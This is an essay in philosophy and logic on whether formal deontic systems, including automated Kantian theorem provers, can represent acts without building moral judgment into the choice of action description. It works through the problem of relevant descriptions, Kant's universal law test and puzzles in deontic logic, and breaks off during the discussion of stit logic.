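# Can formal deontic systems specify action descriptions without encoding moral judgment?

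## Acts, maxims and what a formal ethical system takes as input

In Greek legend, Oedipus killed a stranger in a quarrel on the road, and the stranger was his father. "Killing a stranger" and "killing his father" are both true descriptions of this one act, but many people would judge him differently depending on which description they used. Philosophers have long used the case to discuss how moral rules apply to acts. The problem also arises for computer scientists who write ethical rules in formal logic so that a machine can apply them, because the logic works only on the description someone has entered. If people need moral judgment to choose that description, they make part of the moral evaluation before the logic is applied.

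In Sophocles' *Oedipus Tyrannus*, Oedipus recounts that he fled Corinth, the home of the couple he took for his parents, because an oracle had warned him that he would kill his father. Where three roads meet, an old man in a carriage and the man leading it tried to shove him off the path. Oedipus hit one of them, the old man struck him on the head with a goad, and Oedipus killed him. The old man was Laius, his real father. Friggieri, in *Actions*, treats the killing as a single action that is intentional under the description "killing a man" and unintentional under the description "killing his father". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that all actions are intentional only "under a description". She also used this point against Kant's ethics.

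An action description is any phrase that is true of an act. In a dissertation on the subject, Arthur Ronald Miller starts from the claim that any action has infinitely many true descriptions, and points out that an act may be criminal under one and commendable under another. The relevant description is the one people should use to assess the act morally.

Knowing all the facts does not settle which description of an act counts. Hegel wrote in the *Philosophy of Right* that nobody can accuse Oedipus of parricide, since he did not know whom he was killing, but added that the heroes of Greek tragedy took responsibility for everything they had done. Sophocles' Oedipus takes both positions. He blinds himself over his deeds at the end of *Oedipus Rex*, but says he is innocent in *Oedipus at Colonus*, written about thirty years later. Han-Pile (2025), in *'I suffered my deeds more than I acted them'*,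 traces the reversal to two ways of counting what a person's action is. The restrictive way includes only what the person meant to do and did with reasonable knowledge of the circumstances. The inclusive way includes everything the person brought about in carrying out the intention. On this reading, Oedipus changed his rule for which descriptions count, and need not have learned anything new about the killing.

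An action description can cause trouble even when the agent is not ignorant. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) cites Oedipus, who acted in ignorance, alongside a murderer whose act someone enters as "destroys a collection of cells". This description is accurate, and the murderer may know that it is, but it omits the facts needed to judge the act morally.

### Maxims and the universal law test

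Much of the work on this problem concerns Immanuel Kant, because his best-known moral principle applies to the principle behind an act and so depends heavily on how that principle is worded. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls the principle on which a person in fact acts a maxim, and contrasts it with a law, on which everyone ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) programs Kant's principle into a theorem prover (software that constructs and checks logical proofs) and stores a maxim as the triple (C, A, G), for circumstances, act and goal. Olson keeps the act and the goal but leaves out the circumstances, because people can add details to them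 until a maxim passes.

Every slot in the triple holds a description. On the road, Oedipus might have acted on the maxim "When a stranger strikes me, I will kill him to avenge the blow", but he could not have acted on a maxim about killing his father, because he did not know that the stranger was his father.

Kant's principle is that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out as a test in four steps:

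1. State the maxim of the act you are considering.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts as you propose to act. (This is the universalization step.)
3. Ask whether you can even conceive of your maxim in a world with that law.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on your maxim in that world.

Kant's main illustration is a lying promise. A man needs money that he knows he will never be able to repay, and he knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises repayment. His maxim is to borrow when he is in need and promise repayment, though he knows that he will not repay. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises; people would, in Kant's words, "laugh about every such utterance as vain pretense". But the man can borrow only if a lender believes him. The maxim fails at step three because he has to imagine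 a world in which his promise gets him a loan and in which promises like his get nobody a loan.

In Kant's account, a maxim fails at step three when we cannot even think of it as a universal law, which commentators call a contradiction in conception. This failure produces a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for what we happen to want. Other maxims fail only at step four, by a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone. A world of such people could exist, but he cannot rationally will it, because he may someday need help and would have willed away all hope of getting it. The resulting duty is imperfect, meaning that he must help others sometimes and to some extent.

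The result of Kant's universalization test depends on how the maxim is stated in the first step. The man who borrows money on a lying promise to repay it also "asks a lender for money", and if everyone in need did that, lending could go on as before. This shorter description is true of his plan, so anyone who rejects it has to explain why it leaves out too much.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

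Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorts interpretations of the universal law test by the kind of contradiction involved. On the logical reading, the act becomes inconceivable once everyone does it. If everyone makes false promises, the practice of promising dies out, and nobody can make a promise without it. On the teleological reading, the maxim could not be a law in a nature organized by purposes. If promising serves to create trust, universal false promising makes it poorly suited to that purpose. On the practical reading, the act no longer achieves the agent's own goal, so a false promise made to get money would fail to get it.

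The three readings give nearly the same result for the lying promise but different results for violence. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Killing is not a practice like promising, so it remains possible however many people do it, and on the logical reading no contradiction arises at step three. Paul Dietrichson, who had raised a similar case, dealt with it at step four. Korsgaard answers that step four is the wrong source for this duty because it yields duties that leave latitude or that no law can enforce, while the duty not to kill a child is strict and enforceable.

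The teleological reading can cover natural acts, but only by assigning purposes to them that the agent may not share. In Korsgaard's example, a man who wants to kill himself can accept a world in which the instinct of self-preservation works badly, since he has no use for it. The practical reading takes the purpose from the agent's own maxim, so he cannot disown it. It assumes only that a rational agent who wills an end also wills the necessary means. Someone who makes a lying promise wills the promise as a means to his end, but also wills a world in which making that promise would not achieve anything.

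This reading also neatly explains the two ways a maxim can fail. In a contradiction in conception, universal adoption defeats the maxim's own goal. In a contradiction in the will, it defeats some purpose that any will must have, such as being generally effective in pursuing its ends. The logical reading needs a different sort of contradiction for step four, and the teleological reading tends to make the two failures hard to tell apart.

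Korsgaard requires that all such readings avoid a "morality-laden" conception of rationality. If we defined a rational person as someone opposed to bad consequences, the test would give sensible results, but only because of that definition. Action descriptions raise the same suspicion, as one of Korsgaard's own cases shows. Someone who is second in line for a job considers murdering the front-runner. If the goal is to have the rival dead, universal murder does not defeat it, and Korsgaard accepts that the test then produces no contradiction. The test works if the goal is to secure the job, because a person has to stay alive to hold a job, and the universal law would make every jobholder a target. Korsgaard gives an independent reason for describing the goal the second way, which is that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. That reason does not cover killings for revenge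 or from hatred, where the killer wants no lasting good, and Korsgaard doubts that the test can produce the contradiction it needs in those cases.

### What a formal system contains

To put any of this on a computer, a programmer has to supply a vocabulary of names and predicates, rules of inference, deontic operators, background facts and a moral rule. A deontic operator is a logical symbol for "obligatory", "permitted" or "forbidden". It attaches to a sentence and produces a new sentence, and one operator is enough to define the others. Writing O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the usual scheme:

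- p is permitted when ¬O¬p, that is, when its negation is not obligatory;
- p is forbidden when O¬p, that is, when its negation is obligatory.

The standard system adds general principles, for example that p and ¬p are never both obligatory. None of these principles is about killing or promising, so the logic alone doesn't determine whether Oedipus acted wrongly.

Singh's program can classify an act as obligatory, permissible or prohibited only after someone has written the act as a sentence in the right form. Singh lists translating real situations into that form as an open problem, and writes that the description of a dilemma "plays a large role in determining judgements".

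Moral judgment can enter such a system at five places.

1. The moral rule itself. Olson criticizes earlier systems whose rules were already verdicts on kinds of action, such as "do not harm". A system like that counts a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient as a wrongdoer until somebody writes in an exception.

2. The vocabulary. A predicate named "murder" may bring condemnation with it. "Kill" does not.

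3. The background facts. To derive that lying is wrong, Singh's program needs a definition of lying and the premise that people stop believing a statement if everyone who utters it is lying. That is a claim about human behavior, but a person decides which such claims go in and which stay out.

4. The fitting of the vocabulary to a case. Singh imagines a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory with a hospital beside it. Someone, or some further program, has to decide whether the hospital appears in the maxim.

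5. The choice of a system because its verdicts look right. While writing the program, Singh checked it against eight tests drawn from moral intuition and the philosophical literature. It passed all eight. An earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two and the bare logic none. Some of the tests concern structure, such as the absence of conflicting obligations, but one demands that the system be able to prohibit natural acts like killing. Olson likewise adopts the practical reading partly because it copes with violence.

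These five entries differ in how often they occur. An author chooses a system once and might then run it on cases nobody had in mind at the time. Fitting words to a case has to be done again for every new case, so it is the hardest of the five to finish in advance. The choice of system can also rest on more than its verdicts. For example, Korsgaard's best argument for the practical reading is that it uses the sense of contradiction already present in Kant's account of means and ends.

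### How strongly a system encodes a judgment

The most obvious way to encode moral judgment is to write the verdict into the rules, where anyone who reads them can find it.

A morally loaded term describes and evaluates at once, as "murder" does when it means a wrongful killing; philosophers call many of these words thick terms. If a proof still holds when "kills" replaces "murders" throughout, it did not depend on the evaluation. This check needs some care, because these words can also carry plain facts. Friggieri observes that someone who lies, cheats or murders must know that they are doing so. On this view, Oedipus killed his father but, lacking that knowledge, did not murder him.

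The weakest form of encoded moral judgment, and the hardest to detect, is a set of neutral terms chosen to produce the wanted verdict. Singh reports an example from an argument about marriage. Critics of Kant imagine a man whose maxim gives being a man as the circumstance, marrying another man as the act and a shared life as the goal. They say this maxim fails because reproduction would stop if all men followed it. Kantians often reply that the correct maxim begins "When I love a man", and that version passes. Neither wording contains a moral term. Singh credits the correction to the social fact that people generally marry for love, and if that was the reason, no moral judgment was involved. But someone might also have rewritten the maxim because the old version condemned something they already believed to be innocent, and the new wording would be the same. A reason for the wording that someone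 could have given before seeing the verdict would distinguish the two cases.

A formal system still needs judgment of some kind. Kant grants in his preface that moral laws require "a judgement sharpened by experience" (in the translation titled *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*). Rules that have nothing to do with morality require it too, because somebody has to recognize that an utterance is a promise or that an animal is a dog. If this ability to apply a concept counted as moral judgment, no rulebook could avoid it and the question would be trivial. Moral judgment here means an evaluation of what is right, wrong or morally important. Oedipus needed evidence to discover that the old man in the carriage was Laius. He may have needed something more to hold that this fact bears on what he did and that the color of the carriage does not. Whether that something has to be moral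 is in dispute.

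## The problem of relevant descriptions

A borrower who makes a lying promise to repay is also asking a lender for money. The act fails Kant's universal law test under the first description but passes under the second. Anscombe (1958) made the general point in passing in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, writing that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description" of the act. Anscombe thought, for example, that Kant's convictions about lying were so strict that it never occurred to him that someone might relevantly describe a lie as anything other than simply a lie, such as a lie told in certain circumstances.

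W. D. Ross had already developed that complaint in a commentary on Kant, which Milkman discusses at length in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (1979). A would-be murderer asks where his victim is, and someone answers with a lie. The answer is at once a statement, a lie, and a lie told to a would-be murderer. Kant tests it as a lie and condemns it. Ross replies that the speaker could just as well test the narrowest description, and that society might go better if people habitually lied to murderers. Ross attributes the conflict between descriptions to their different levels of abstraction. Milkman points out that it can arise without such differences, since one act may be both "telling a lie" and "helping out a friend", and neither description is more abstract than the other.

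Anscombe asks for stipulations without saying whether they have to be moral ones, but another passage of the same paper suggests that they would be hard to write either way. If a customer orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, the customer normally owes the grocer money. Special circumstances can change this, for example if the exchange is a scene in a film. Anscombe holds that no theory can provide for all such circumstances, because one can always imagine a further one that alters the effect of the rest. This difficulty concerns the word "owes" and arises before anyone asks whether the customer ought to pay.

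### From principles to acts

O'Neill, in *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2013), a chapter of a book first published in 1975, turns the objection into an argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A universality test examines principles, but people want it to tell them which acts they may do.
2. Indefinitely many descriptions are true of any act, and of any agent.
3. A principle covers an act if it contains at least one true description of the act and at least one true description of the agent.
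4. So indefinitely many principles cover each act. Each principle also covers many acts, since people can act on it repeatedly and in various ways.
5. The test alone can settle whether an act is acceptable only if all the principles covering the act pass, or all of them fail.
6. This is unusual.
7. So anyone who wants guidance from the test needs a method for selecting one description of the agent and one of the act.

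Milkman illustrates the fourth step with voting rights. "Citizen X ought to have the right to vote in 1976" is an instance of a principle about citizens. If X happens to be a drunken bricklayer, it is also an instance of a principle that gives drunken bricklayers the vote and doesn't mention citizenship.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is easier to dispute. A principle can cover an act without being the one the agent acted on, and O'Neill's own solution is to test the description on which the agent acts. The fifth step may also look too strict. An act might be permissible if at least one of the maxims covering it passes, or only if all of them do. Either rule would remove the need to select a maxim, so it matters how easily people can find maxims that pass and maxims that fail.

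### The lying promise under five descriptions

Suppose the borrower in Kant's example is named John Doe, wants the money for his sister's operation, and knows he can never repay it. Every description in the table is then true of him and what he does. The verdicts follow the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if its act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted the maxim.

| Maxim | If everyone in those circumstances did this | Verdict |
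|---|---|---|
| When I need money, I will promise falsely to repay a loan, in order to get the money. | Lenders stop believing promises to repay. | Fails |
| When I need money, I will ask a lender for it, in order to get the money. | Lenders go on lending to people they trust. | Passes |
| When my sister needs an operation, I will find the money, so that she can have it. | More people pay for their sisters' operations. | Passes |
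| When I need money for my sister's operation, I will promise falsely to repay a loan, in order to get the money. | Lenders stop believing people who mention a sister's operation. People who keep quiet about it may still get loans. | Depends on what he tells the lender |
| When I need money and my name is John Doe, I will promise falsely to repay a loan, in order to get the money. | A few people lie to lenders, and promises in general remain credible. | Passes, unless the lender knows how people of that name behave |

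"Asking a lender" and "finding the money" pass because they leave out the lie, while the John Doe maxim includes the lie and passes because it adds a detail. Philosophers have invented many such tailored maxims, loaded with irrelevant detail so that they pass. Allen Wood's version limits the lying promise to Tuesday, August 21, and to a lender named Hildreth Milton Flitcraft.

The exception in the John Doe verdict is a real weakness of that maxim. In the test's imagined world, it is a law that people named John Doe lie when they need money. A lender who knows this law and hears the borrower's name will refuse the loan, so the maxim defeats itself after all. But the borrower can choose a hidden detail instead, such as a mole on his left shoulder. Lenders could not identify the people with such a mole, and there are too few of them for their lies to destroy trust in general. *Formulating Maxims*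 proposes a rule against names, dates and times in maxims, which would exclude John Doe but not the mole. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who write on machine ethics, have a stronger filter that admits only the most general reasons the agent accepts.

John Doe's name is irrelevant in one sense, because it has no part in how his lie gets him the money. His sister's operation is irrelevant in the same sense if he never mentions it to the lender, yet many people would think that it bears on whether he may lie. So a detail that makes no difference to how an act works can still make a moral difference. Anyone who calls a maxim "tailored" has already decided, on grounds other than the universal law test, that its extra details do not matter.

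The conflicting verdicts are a problem for the test both as a decision procedure and as a criterion. In *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, Timmons defines a decision procedure as a method for finding out whether an act is right, and a criterion as a statement of what makes it right. As a decision procedure, the test does not tell John Doe which maxim to examine. The problem is deeper for the test as a criterion, because if having a maxim that passes makes an act right and having one that fails makes it wrong, then his one act is both right and wrong.

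### Conditions that fit only one person

A condition that is true of one person alone removes the effect of the universalization step entirely. Let C be the condition, A the act and a the agent. "Everyone in C does A" is

∀x(Cx → Ax).

Suppose that a is in C and nobody else is, so that

∀x(Cx ↔ x = a).

We can then replace "x is in C" with "x is a", which gives

∀x(x = a → Ax).

This is true exactly when Aa is true, so the supposed law for everyone requires only that one person, a, does A. If a lie succeeds when one person tells it, it still succeeds when "everyone in C" tells it.

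Don Locke's "The Trivializability of Universalizability" (1968) makes the best-known argument of this kind. It targets R. M. Hare, who held that the logic of moral language commits anyone who judges one case to judging all relevantly similar cases the same way. As LeMasters recounts the argument in *Hare on Universalizability*, Locke imagines a man who claims the right to rule because his name is Nimrod Q. Poindexter, and who accepts that everyone with that name ought to rule. Locke expects Hare to answer that a name is not morally relevant, and replies that this is "to import a moral element into an argument supposed to be purely logical". Logic requires Poindexter to give some reason, and he has given one. People have sincerely held a belief with the same structure, the divine right of kings, according to which whoever has God's authority to rule ought to rule, and only one person has it.

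Hare could still challenge Poindexter. In Hare's example, a creditor wants to have his debtor imprisoned but also owes money to someone else. He may treat a difference between the two cases as relevant only if he would still do so with the roles reversed. Similarly, Poindexter would have to accept being ruled by someone else if that person were named Obadiah. This challenge is possible because the derivation above assumed only that a is in fact the only person in C, and in an imagined case someone else could have the name. The challenge fails if the condition is simply "being a", which nobody else could satisfy, and Locke objected that Hare never showed that moral principles cannot refer to individuals.

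LeMasters defends Hare by arguing that he offered a test of consistency and never promised that everyone who passed it would judge well. That seems right about Hare, but it means that the logic alone does not exclude a person's name as a reason. A Poindexter who sincerely accepts his fate as Obadiah passes the test, so the result depends on what he is willing to tolerate.

Two other replies are meant to keep the principle from becoming trivial. Gewirth argues in *The non-trivializability of universalizability* that an acceptable reason that seems to single out one person either compares people, and so applies to others in proportion, or picks out a unique property that still resembles properties of other people. In the first case, if the neediest borrower may lie because of his need, the next neediest has almost as good an excuse. The argument works well for need, but to say that Poindexter's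 name resembles other people's names, we have to decide which resemblances count.

Rabinowicz describes a dilemma for the principle that similar things have similar moral characteristics. If "similar" means alike in every respect, the principle is trivial, because on Leibniz's view two things alike in every respect are one thing. If it means alike in the relevant respects, the principle is unclear, because the notion of relevance is opaque. Rabinowicz argues that one version of the principle avoids triviality without mentioning relevance. But even if that version succeeds, it would only require similar verdicts on similar cases, and John Doe would still have five maxims to choose from.

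Ross thought the only safe way to apply Kant's test was to put every true detail into the maxim, which might also avoid the choice. But he saw that this made the test pointless, because judging whether everyone should tell a lie exactly like mine in circumstances exactly like mine is as hard as judging my own lie. Milkman adds that a complete description would leave only one person in the class. The maxim would therefore become the trivial law "a does A" again.

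Anyone who leaves details out of a maxim needs a reason for stopping where they do, because the next detail might reverse the verdict. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, takes an example from Jonathan Dancy, a critic of general moral principles. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offense. If the court convicted that person unjustly, causing the pain is wrong again.

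### Innocent maxims that fail

The test can also produce false rejections, in which it rejects a maxim for an act that nobody thinks wrong. Suppose someone adopts the maxim "I will play tennis at the hour when the courts are emptiest, in order to avoid waiting". If everyone who wanted to play did this, that hour would become the most crowded and they would all have to wait. Universal adoption would defeat the maxim's goal, as it does with the lying promise, so the maxim fails on the practical reading. But "I will play tennis when a court is free" describes the same act and passes.

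Marcus George Singer, who defended a relative of Kant's test, tried to prevent such results. He argues that if the consequences of everyone's doing something would be undesirable, nobody has the right to do it. But if everyone ate at the same restaurant at six o'clock, hardly anyone would get dinner, yet it is not wrong to eat there then. Singer answers that the same argument would work for every other restaurant and place, and so would show that nobody ought to eat at all. He calls such an argument "reiterable" and treats it as invalid.

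Milkman objects that Singer calls the time and place arbitrary without having a criterion for which details are arbitrary. This is only partly fair, because we can check whether an argument repeats for every restaurant without holding any moral view about restaurants. In this case, Singer has a test of description that needs little or no moral judgment. But the test is limited. Singer wants to permit lies that save a life and forbid lies told for convenience, and Milkman imagines a lie that is told for convenience and also saves a life. Neither description mentions an arbitrary time or place, so the test rules out neither, even though Singer's argument makes the lie wrong under one and permissible under the other.

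False rejections and tailored maxims rule out the two ways of skipping O'Neill's fifth step. One is to permit an act whenever at least one maxim covering it passes the test. People could then justify almost anything by adding an irrelevant detail to the maxim, such as a mole, or leaving out a relevant one, such as a lie. The other is to require every maxim covering the act to pass, which would forbid most ordinary acts, including playing tennis and eating at a restaurant. The test therefore needs a way to select the maxim.

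### Theories other than Kant's

O'Neill says that any theory faces this problem if it sets a condition on principles and claims to guide action. The argument supports this, because none of its seven steps mentions a contradiction or a rational will. One could replace Kant's condition with "reasonable people would agree to this principle" or "general obedience to this principle would have the best results". As long as some of the principles covering an act meet the condition and others do not, the verdict depends on which principle someone chooses to test. The same is true of Singh's program, since whoever enters the maxim has chosen a row of the table.

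Anscombe brought the same charge against John Stuart Mill. On her reading, Mill held that we should follow a principle based on utility if an act falls under exactly one, and calculate the consequences of the particular act if it falls under none or under several that conflict. But if an act falls under any such principle, we can nearly always describe it so that it falls under several. Mill's rule for acts that fall under exactly one principle would then hardly ever apply.

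The problem is easier to meet for a theory that assesses acts directly. Milkman argues that Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism can meet it, since it compares the pleasure and pain that the available acts would produce. A killing has the same effects whether we describe it as "killing a rival" or as "destroying a collection of cells". David Lyons, in a book on utilitarianism that Milkman discusses, extended the idea to theories that assess an act by what would happen if everyone did the same. For such a theory, a description should include only the properties of an act that help to produce good or bad effects. To use Milkman's example, it should leave out that an act took place "on Tuesday in a sleazy hotel in Peoria" unless that changes the effects.

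Lyons's criterion gives a definite answer to the question of relevance, and someone could apply much of it using only knowledge of causes. But Lyons has to know which effects are good and which are bad before he can tell which causes to look for, and he takes this from utilitarianism. So he makes the moral judgment once, when he chooses the theory, and doesn't have to make it again for every case. He also warns that his criterion may conflict with what people ordinarily regard as morally relevant. Kant's test has no comparable list of good effects from which to derive a standard of relevance.

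### Schumski's diagnosis

Irina Schumski thinks that Kant's readers have created the problem by misunderstanding what makes a principle universal. On the usual interpretation, the universal law test must be supplemented by an account of moral sensibility, an agent's ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally. In *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, Schumski (2017) argues that any such account would make the test superfluous. Milkman (1979) had similarly concluded that adding a criterion of relevance makes Kant's test either unworkable or redundant.

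The threat of redundancy is clearest if the supplement classes deceiving a lender as relevant because it is wrong, since that leaves nothing to test. A supplement could instead require John Doe to mention any deception and any threat to someone's life, and the test would still be needed to determine whether a maxim containing both passes. But the description would still depend on moral judgment, because somebody has to decide that deception and danger to life matter.

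Schumski rejects the common assumption that a universal principle about a type of action must apply to every act of that type. If a principle about lying has to hold for every lie, then every justified exception has to go into the description before the test begins, and "lying" becomes "lying, except to murderers", with more exceptions to follow. Other general statements allow exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" remains true although some dogs have lost one. If moral principles were universal in this looser sense, a person could test a maxim about lying for money without first listing every case in which a lie is justified.

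A looser sense of "universal" that allows exceptions would be a good reply to Anscombe's complaint about lying and to Ross's case of the murderer at the door. It helps less with John Doe, because "asking a lender for money" is another description of the same act as "promising falsely", not an exception to it, and the looser sense gives no reason to prefer either description. It also doesn't settle which cases are exceptions. People recognize that a dog with three legs is still a dog because they know what dogs are normally like, and they would need comparable knowledge about lies to see that the murderer's question is a special case.

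Schumski's positive proposal goes further and treats the universal law formula itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility. On this view, noticing what matters in a situation is already part of applying the formula, so people do not choose a description first and apply the formula afterward. If that is correct, Kant's theory needs no separate method for selecting descriptions. But a programmer could not use the formula to check a maxim that someone else had already written, because choosing the words would have been part of applying the formula.

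## How deontic logics represent actions

A programmer who writes an ethical rule in formal logic must first decide what "obligatory" and "forbidden" apply to. Logicians have applied them to propositions, changes of state, programs, choices among possible futures, and events. The decision determines whether a verdict on one description of an act also applies to other descriptions of the same act.

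### Acts as propositions

Standard deontic logic applies its operators to propositions. "Oedipus ought not to kill his father" becomes "it ought to be that Oedipus does not kill his father", written O¬f, where f stands for "Oedipus kills his father". Logicians usually interpret such formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. In the acceptable worlds, everyone does what they ought to. Op is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and p is permitted when it holds in at least one.

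Let s be "Oedipus kills a man on the road". In the legend both s and f are true, but they are different propositions, because the man might have been somebody else. A user can therefore assert without contradiction that f is forbidden and s is permitted. The logic has no symbol for the one act that both sentences describe, so it cannot express the question of which description is relevant.

Under the closure rule, an obligation carries over from one description to any description it entails, so if A entails B, then "ought A" entails "ought B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof. Suppose that A → B is a theorem. The standard system makes every theorem obligatory, so O(A → B) holds. The axiom O(A → B) → (OA → OB) then gives OA → OB.

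An obligation under a specific description thus implies an obligation under a more general one, while a prohibition under a general description implies a prohibition under a more specific one. If A entails B, then ¬B entails ¬A, so O¬B entails O¬A. For example, a prohibition on lying promises also prohibits lying promises made on a Tuesday.

The closure rule makes tailored maxims useless inside the logic, but it also means that a user cannot simply enter the results of Kant's test. The test rejects the maxim of making a lying promise but passes the same maxim when it is restricted to people with a mole on the left shoulder. If the user enters the first result as a prohibition on lying promises, the closure rule extends the prohibition to those people, which contradicts the second result.

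The rule applies only when one action description entails another. "Kills a rival" does not logically entail "destroys a collection of cells", although a user could add the connection as an axiom. A prohibition on destroying cells would then extend to killing, but a prohibition on killing would still not extend to destroying cells, so it would not cover a murder that someone had entered only as the destruction of cells.

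Two old puzzles show that the closure rule produces obligations it shouldn't. In 1941, the legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that, under this rule, if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. You could then fulfill the second obligation by burning the letter. Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle starts from the claim that Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. If we write this as O(h ∧ r), with h for the help and r for the robbery, the rule gives O(r), which means the robbery ought to have happened.

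A natural repair for Prior's case is to move the robbery outside the obligation operator and write r ∧ Oh. Somebody then has to decide which parts of "helping a man whom someone has robbed" belong to the act and which belong to its circumstances. Anyone who writes a Kantian maxim has to divide a situation in the same way.

### The gentle murder paradox

James Forrester published a harder version in 1984. Let m be "Smith murders Jones" and g be "Smith murders Jones gently". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out essentially this derivation:

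1. O¬m. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. m → Og. If Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently.
3. m. Smith murders Jones.
4. Og, from 2 and 3.
5. g → m, because a gentle murder is a murder.
6. Om, from 4 and 5 by the closure rule.
7. ¬O¬m, from 6, because the standard system does not allow conflicting obligations.

Line 7 contradicts line 1. Line 6 is a problem even without that contradiction, since it obliges Smith to commit a murder because he is going to commit one.

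According to Joaquin's (2023) reconstruction in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, Forrester derived line 2 from O(m → g), using a further principle to move the operator inside the conditional. That principle is not a theorem of the standard system. Stopping at O(m → g) would avoid it, but this formula is too weak to express a preference for gentleness, because it already follows from O¬m by the closure rule, as does "it ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does it violently".

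Many logicians instead use a conditional operator, O(g | m), which is true when the murder is gentle in the best worlds where it occurs. This is compatible with O¬m, and Og does not follow from it even if Smith murders Jones. The drawback is that we cannot conclude what Smith ought to do even when we know that m is true, and we usually want a conditional obligation to support that conclusion. Singh's program for testing Kantian maxims uses a conditional operator of this general kind.

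Others give up the closure rule. In the weakest such system that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, only logically equivalent descriptions must get the same verdict, and some recent systems drop even that requirement. But people rely on the rule for ordinary inferences, such as the one from "you ought to apologize and pay" to "you ought to pay". Hansen, replying to a proposal by Sven Danielsson, argues that restricting the rule would not solve Ross's puzzle.

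### Acts as events

In *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder* (1985), Sinnott-Armstrong treats the murder as an event with properties. This is Donald Davidson's analysis of action sentences, on which "Smith murders Jones gently" means that there is an event e that is a murder of Jones by Smith and is gentle. The operator can then go in two places:

- O∃e(Me ∧ Ge): it ought to be that a gentle murder takes place.
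- ∃e(Me ∧ OGe): there is a murder, and it ought to be gentle.

Only the lower formula expresses what we mean by telling a murderer to be gentle. It places the murder outside the operator, so the closure rule cannot make the murder obligatory. This resembles the repair of Prior's puzzle, which Forrester had thought unavailable here because "gently" is an adverb, not a separate sentence that one could move.

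With this solution, the paradox still returns if a user defines G as "is a gentle murder", because Ge then entails Me. The solution also requires a view about when events are the same. Suppose that Smith stabs Jones and that only poison would have been gentle. If we say that this very event ought to have been gentle, we seem to have to accept that the stabbing could have been a poisoning.

Even counting the events is difficult. In *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, Bennett (1973) describes a duel in which A shoots B at dawn and B dies at dusk. At noon A has shot B but has not yet killed him, which suggests that the shooting and the killing are two events. If they are, a prohibition on the killing does not automatically cover the shooting.

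Treating actions as events with properties removes the need to select one description of each action. Oedipus's killing of Laius is one event, and it is both the killing of a stranger and the killing of a father. A rule that condemns every event with the property "kills the agent's father" condemns this one, however else people describe it. Someone must still make sure that the system contains the fact that Laius was Oedipus's father.

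### Acts as changes and as programs

Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 work established modern deontic logic, first applied deontic operators to acts and later analyzed acts as changes of state. Opening a window, for example, changes a world in which it is closed into one in which it is open. Oedipus changed a world in which Laius was alive into one in which Laius was dead. This change can be described as the death of a stranger or the death of a father, and the analysis gives no reason to prefer either description.

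Dynamic deontic logic builds on the idea by treating acts as programs, which a person can run one after another or at the same time. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on a system of this kind that he introduced in 1988. It has a marker V for a state in which someone has violated a rule. Where [α]V means that V holds after every way of carrying out α,

Fα = [α]V,

so an act is forbidden when every way of doing it leads to a violation. An act is permitted when at least one way of doing it does not.

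A step in Meyer's system is a set of basic actions that happen together, and the name of a basic action applies to every step that contains it. John Doe's step might contain "asks a lender for money", "promises falsely" and "seeks money for an operation". If promising falsely is forbidden, his step leads to a violation. This no longer conflicts with the permission to ask a lender for money, because that permission means only that some steps containing the request avoid a violation.

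They stop conflicting only if the user has put "promises falsely" into the step. Meyer also treats actions with different names as different actions, even if their effects are the same, and admits that this choice may be controversial. A step containing only "destroys a collection of cells" is therefore a way of not killing, even if a man is dead at the end of it. The user could still mark the resulting state as a violation, and the step would then lead to a violation whatever it was called, but the user would have to judge which states are violations.

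Meyer handles gentle murder with several markers. A gentle murder violates the rule against killing, while a violent one also violates the rule about gentleness. The contradiction does not arise, partly because this logic can express what would follow if someone acted, but not that Smith in fact murders Jones.

Ron van der Meyden pointed out another problem with descriptions in the original system, which assessed a sequence of acts only by the state at the end. If opening a door is permitted once the president has been killed, then killing the president and then opening the door is also permitted. An assassin's conduct could thus be forbidden when described only as the killing, but permitted when the description also includes opening the door. Van der Meyden instead marks each individual change as acceptable or not, and a sequence is acceptable only if every change in it is.

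### Acts as choices

Stit logic, named after "sees to it that", represents an agent at a moment when several futures are possible. Each available choice rules some of them out. Roughly, the agent sees to it that p if p holds in all the futures that remain after the choice and would not have been certain otherwise. Horty and Pacuit (2017) explain in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* that this approach concentrates on the result the agent secures, not on the action performed. If Oedipus's blow was sure to kill, he saw to it that a stranger died and that his father died.

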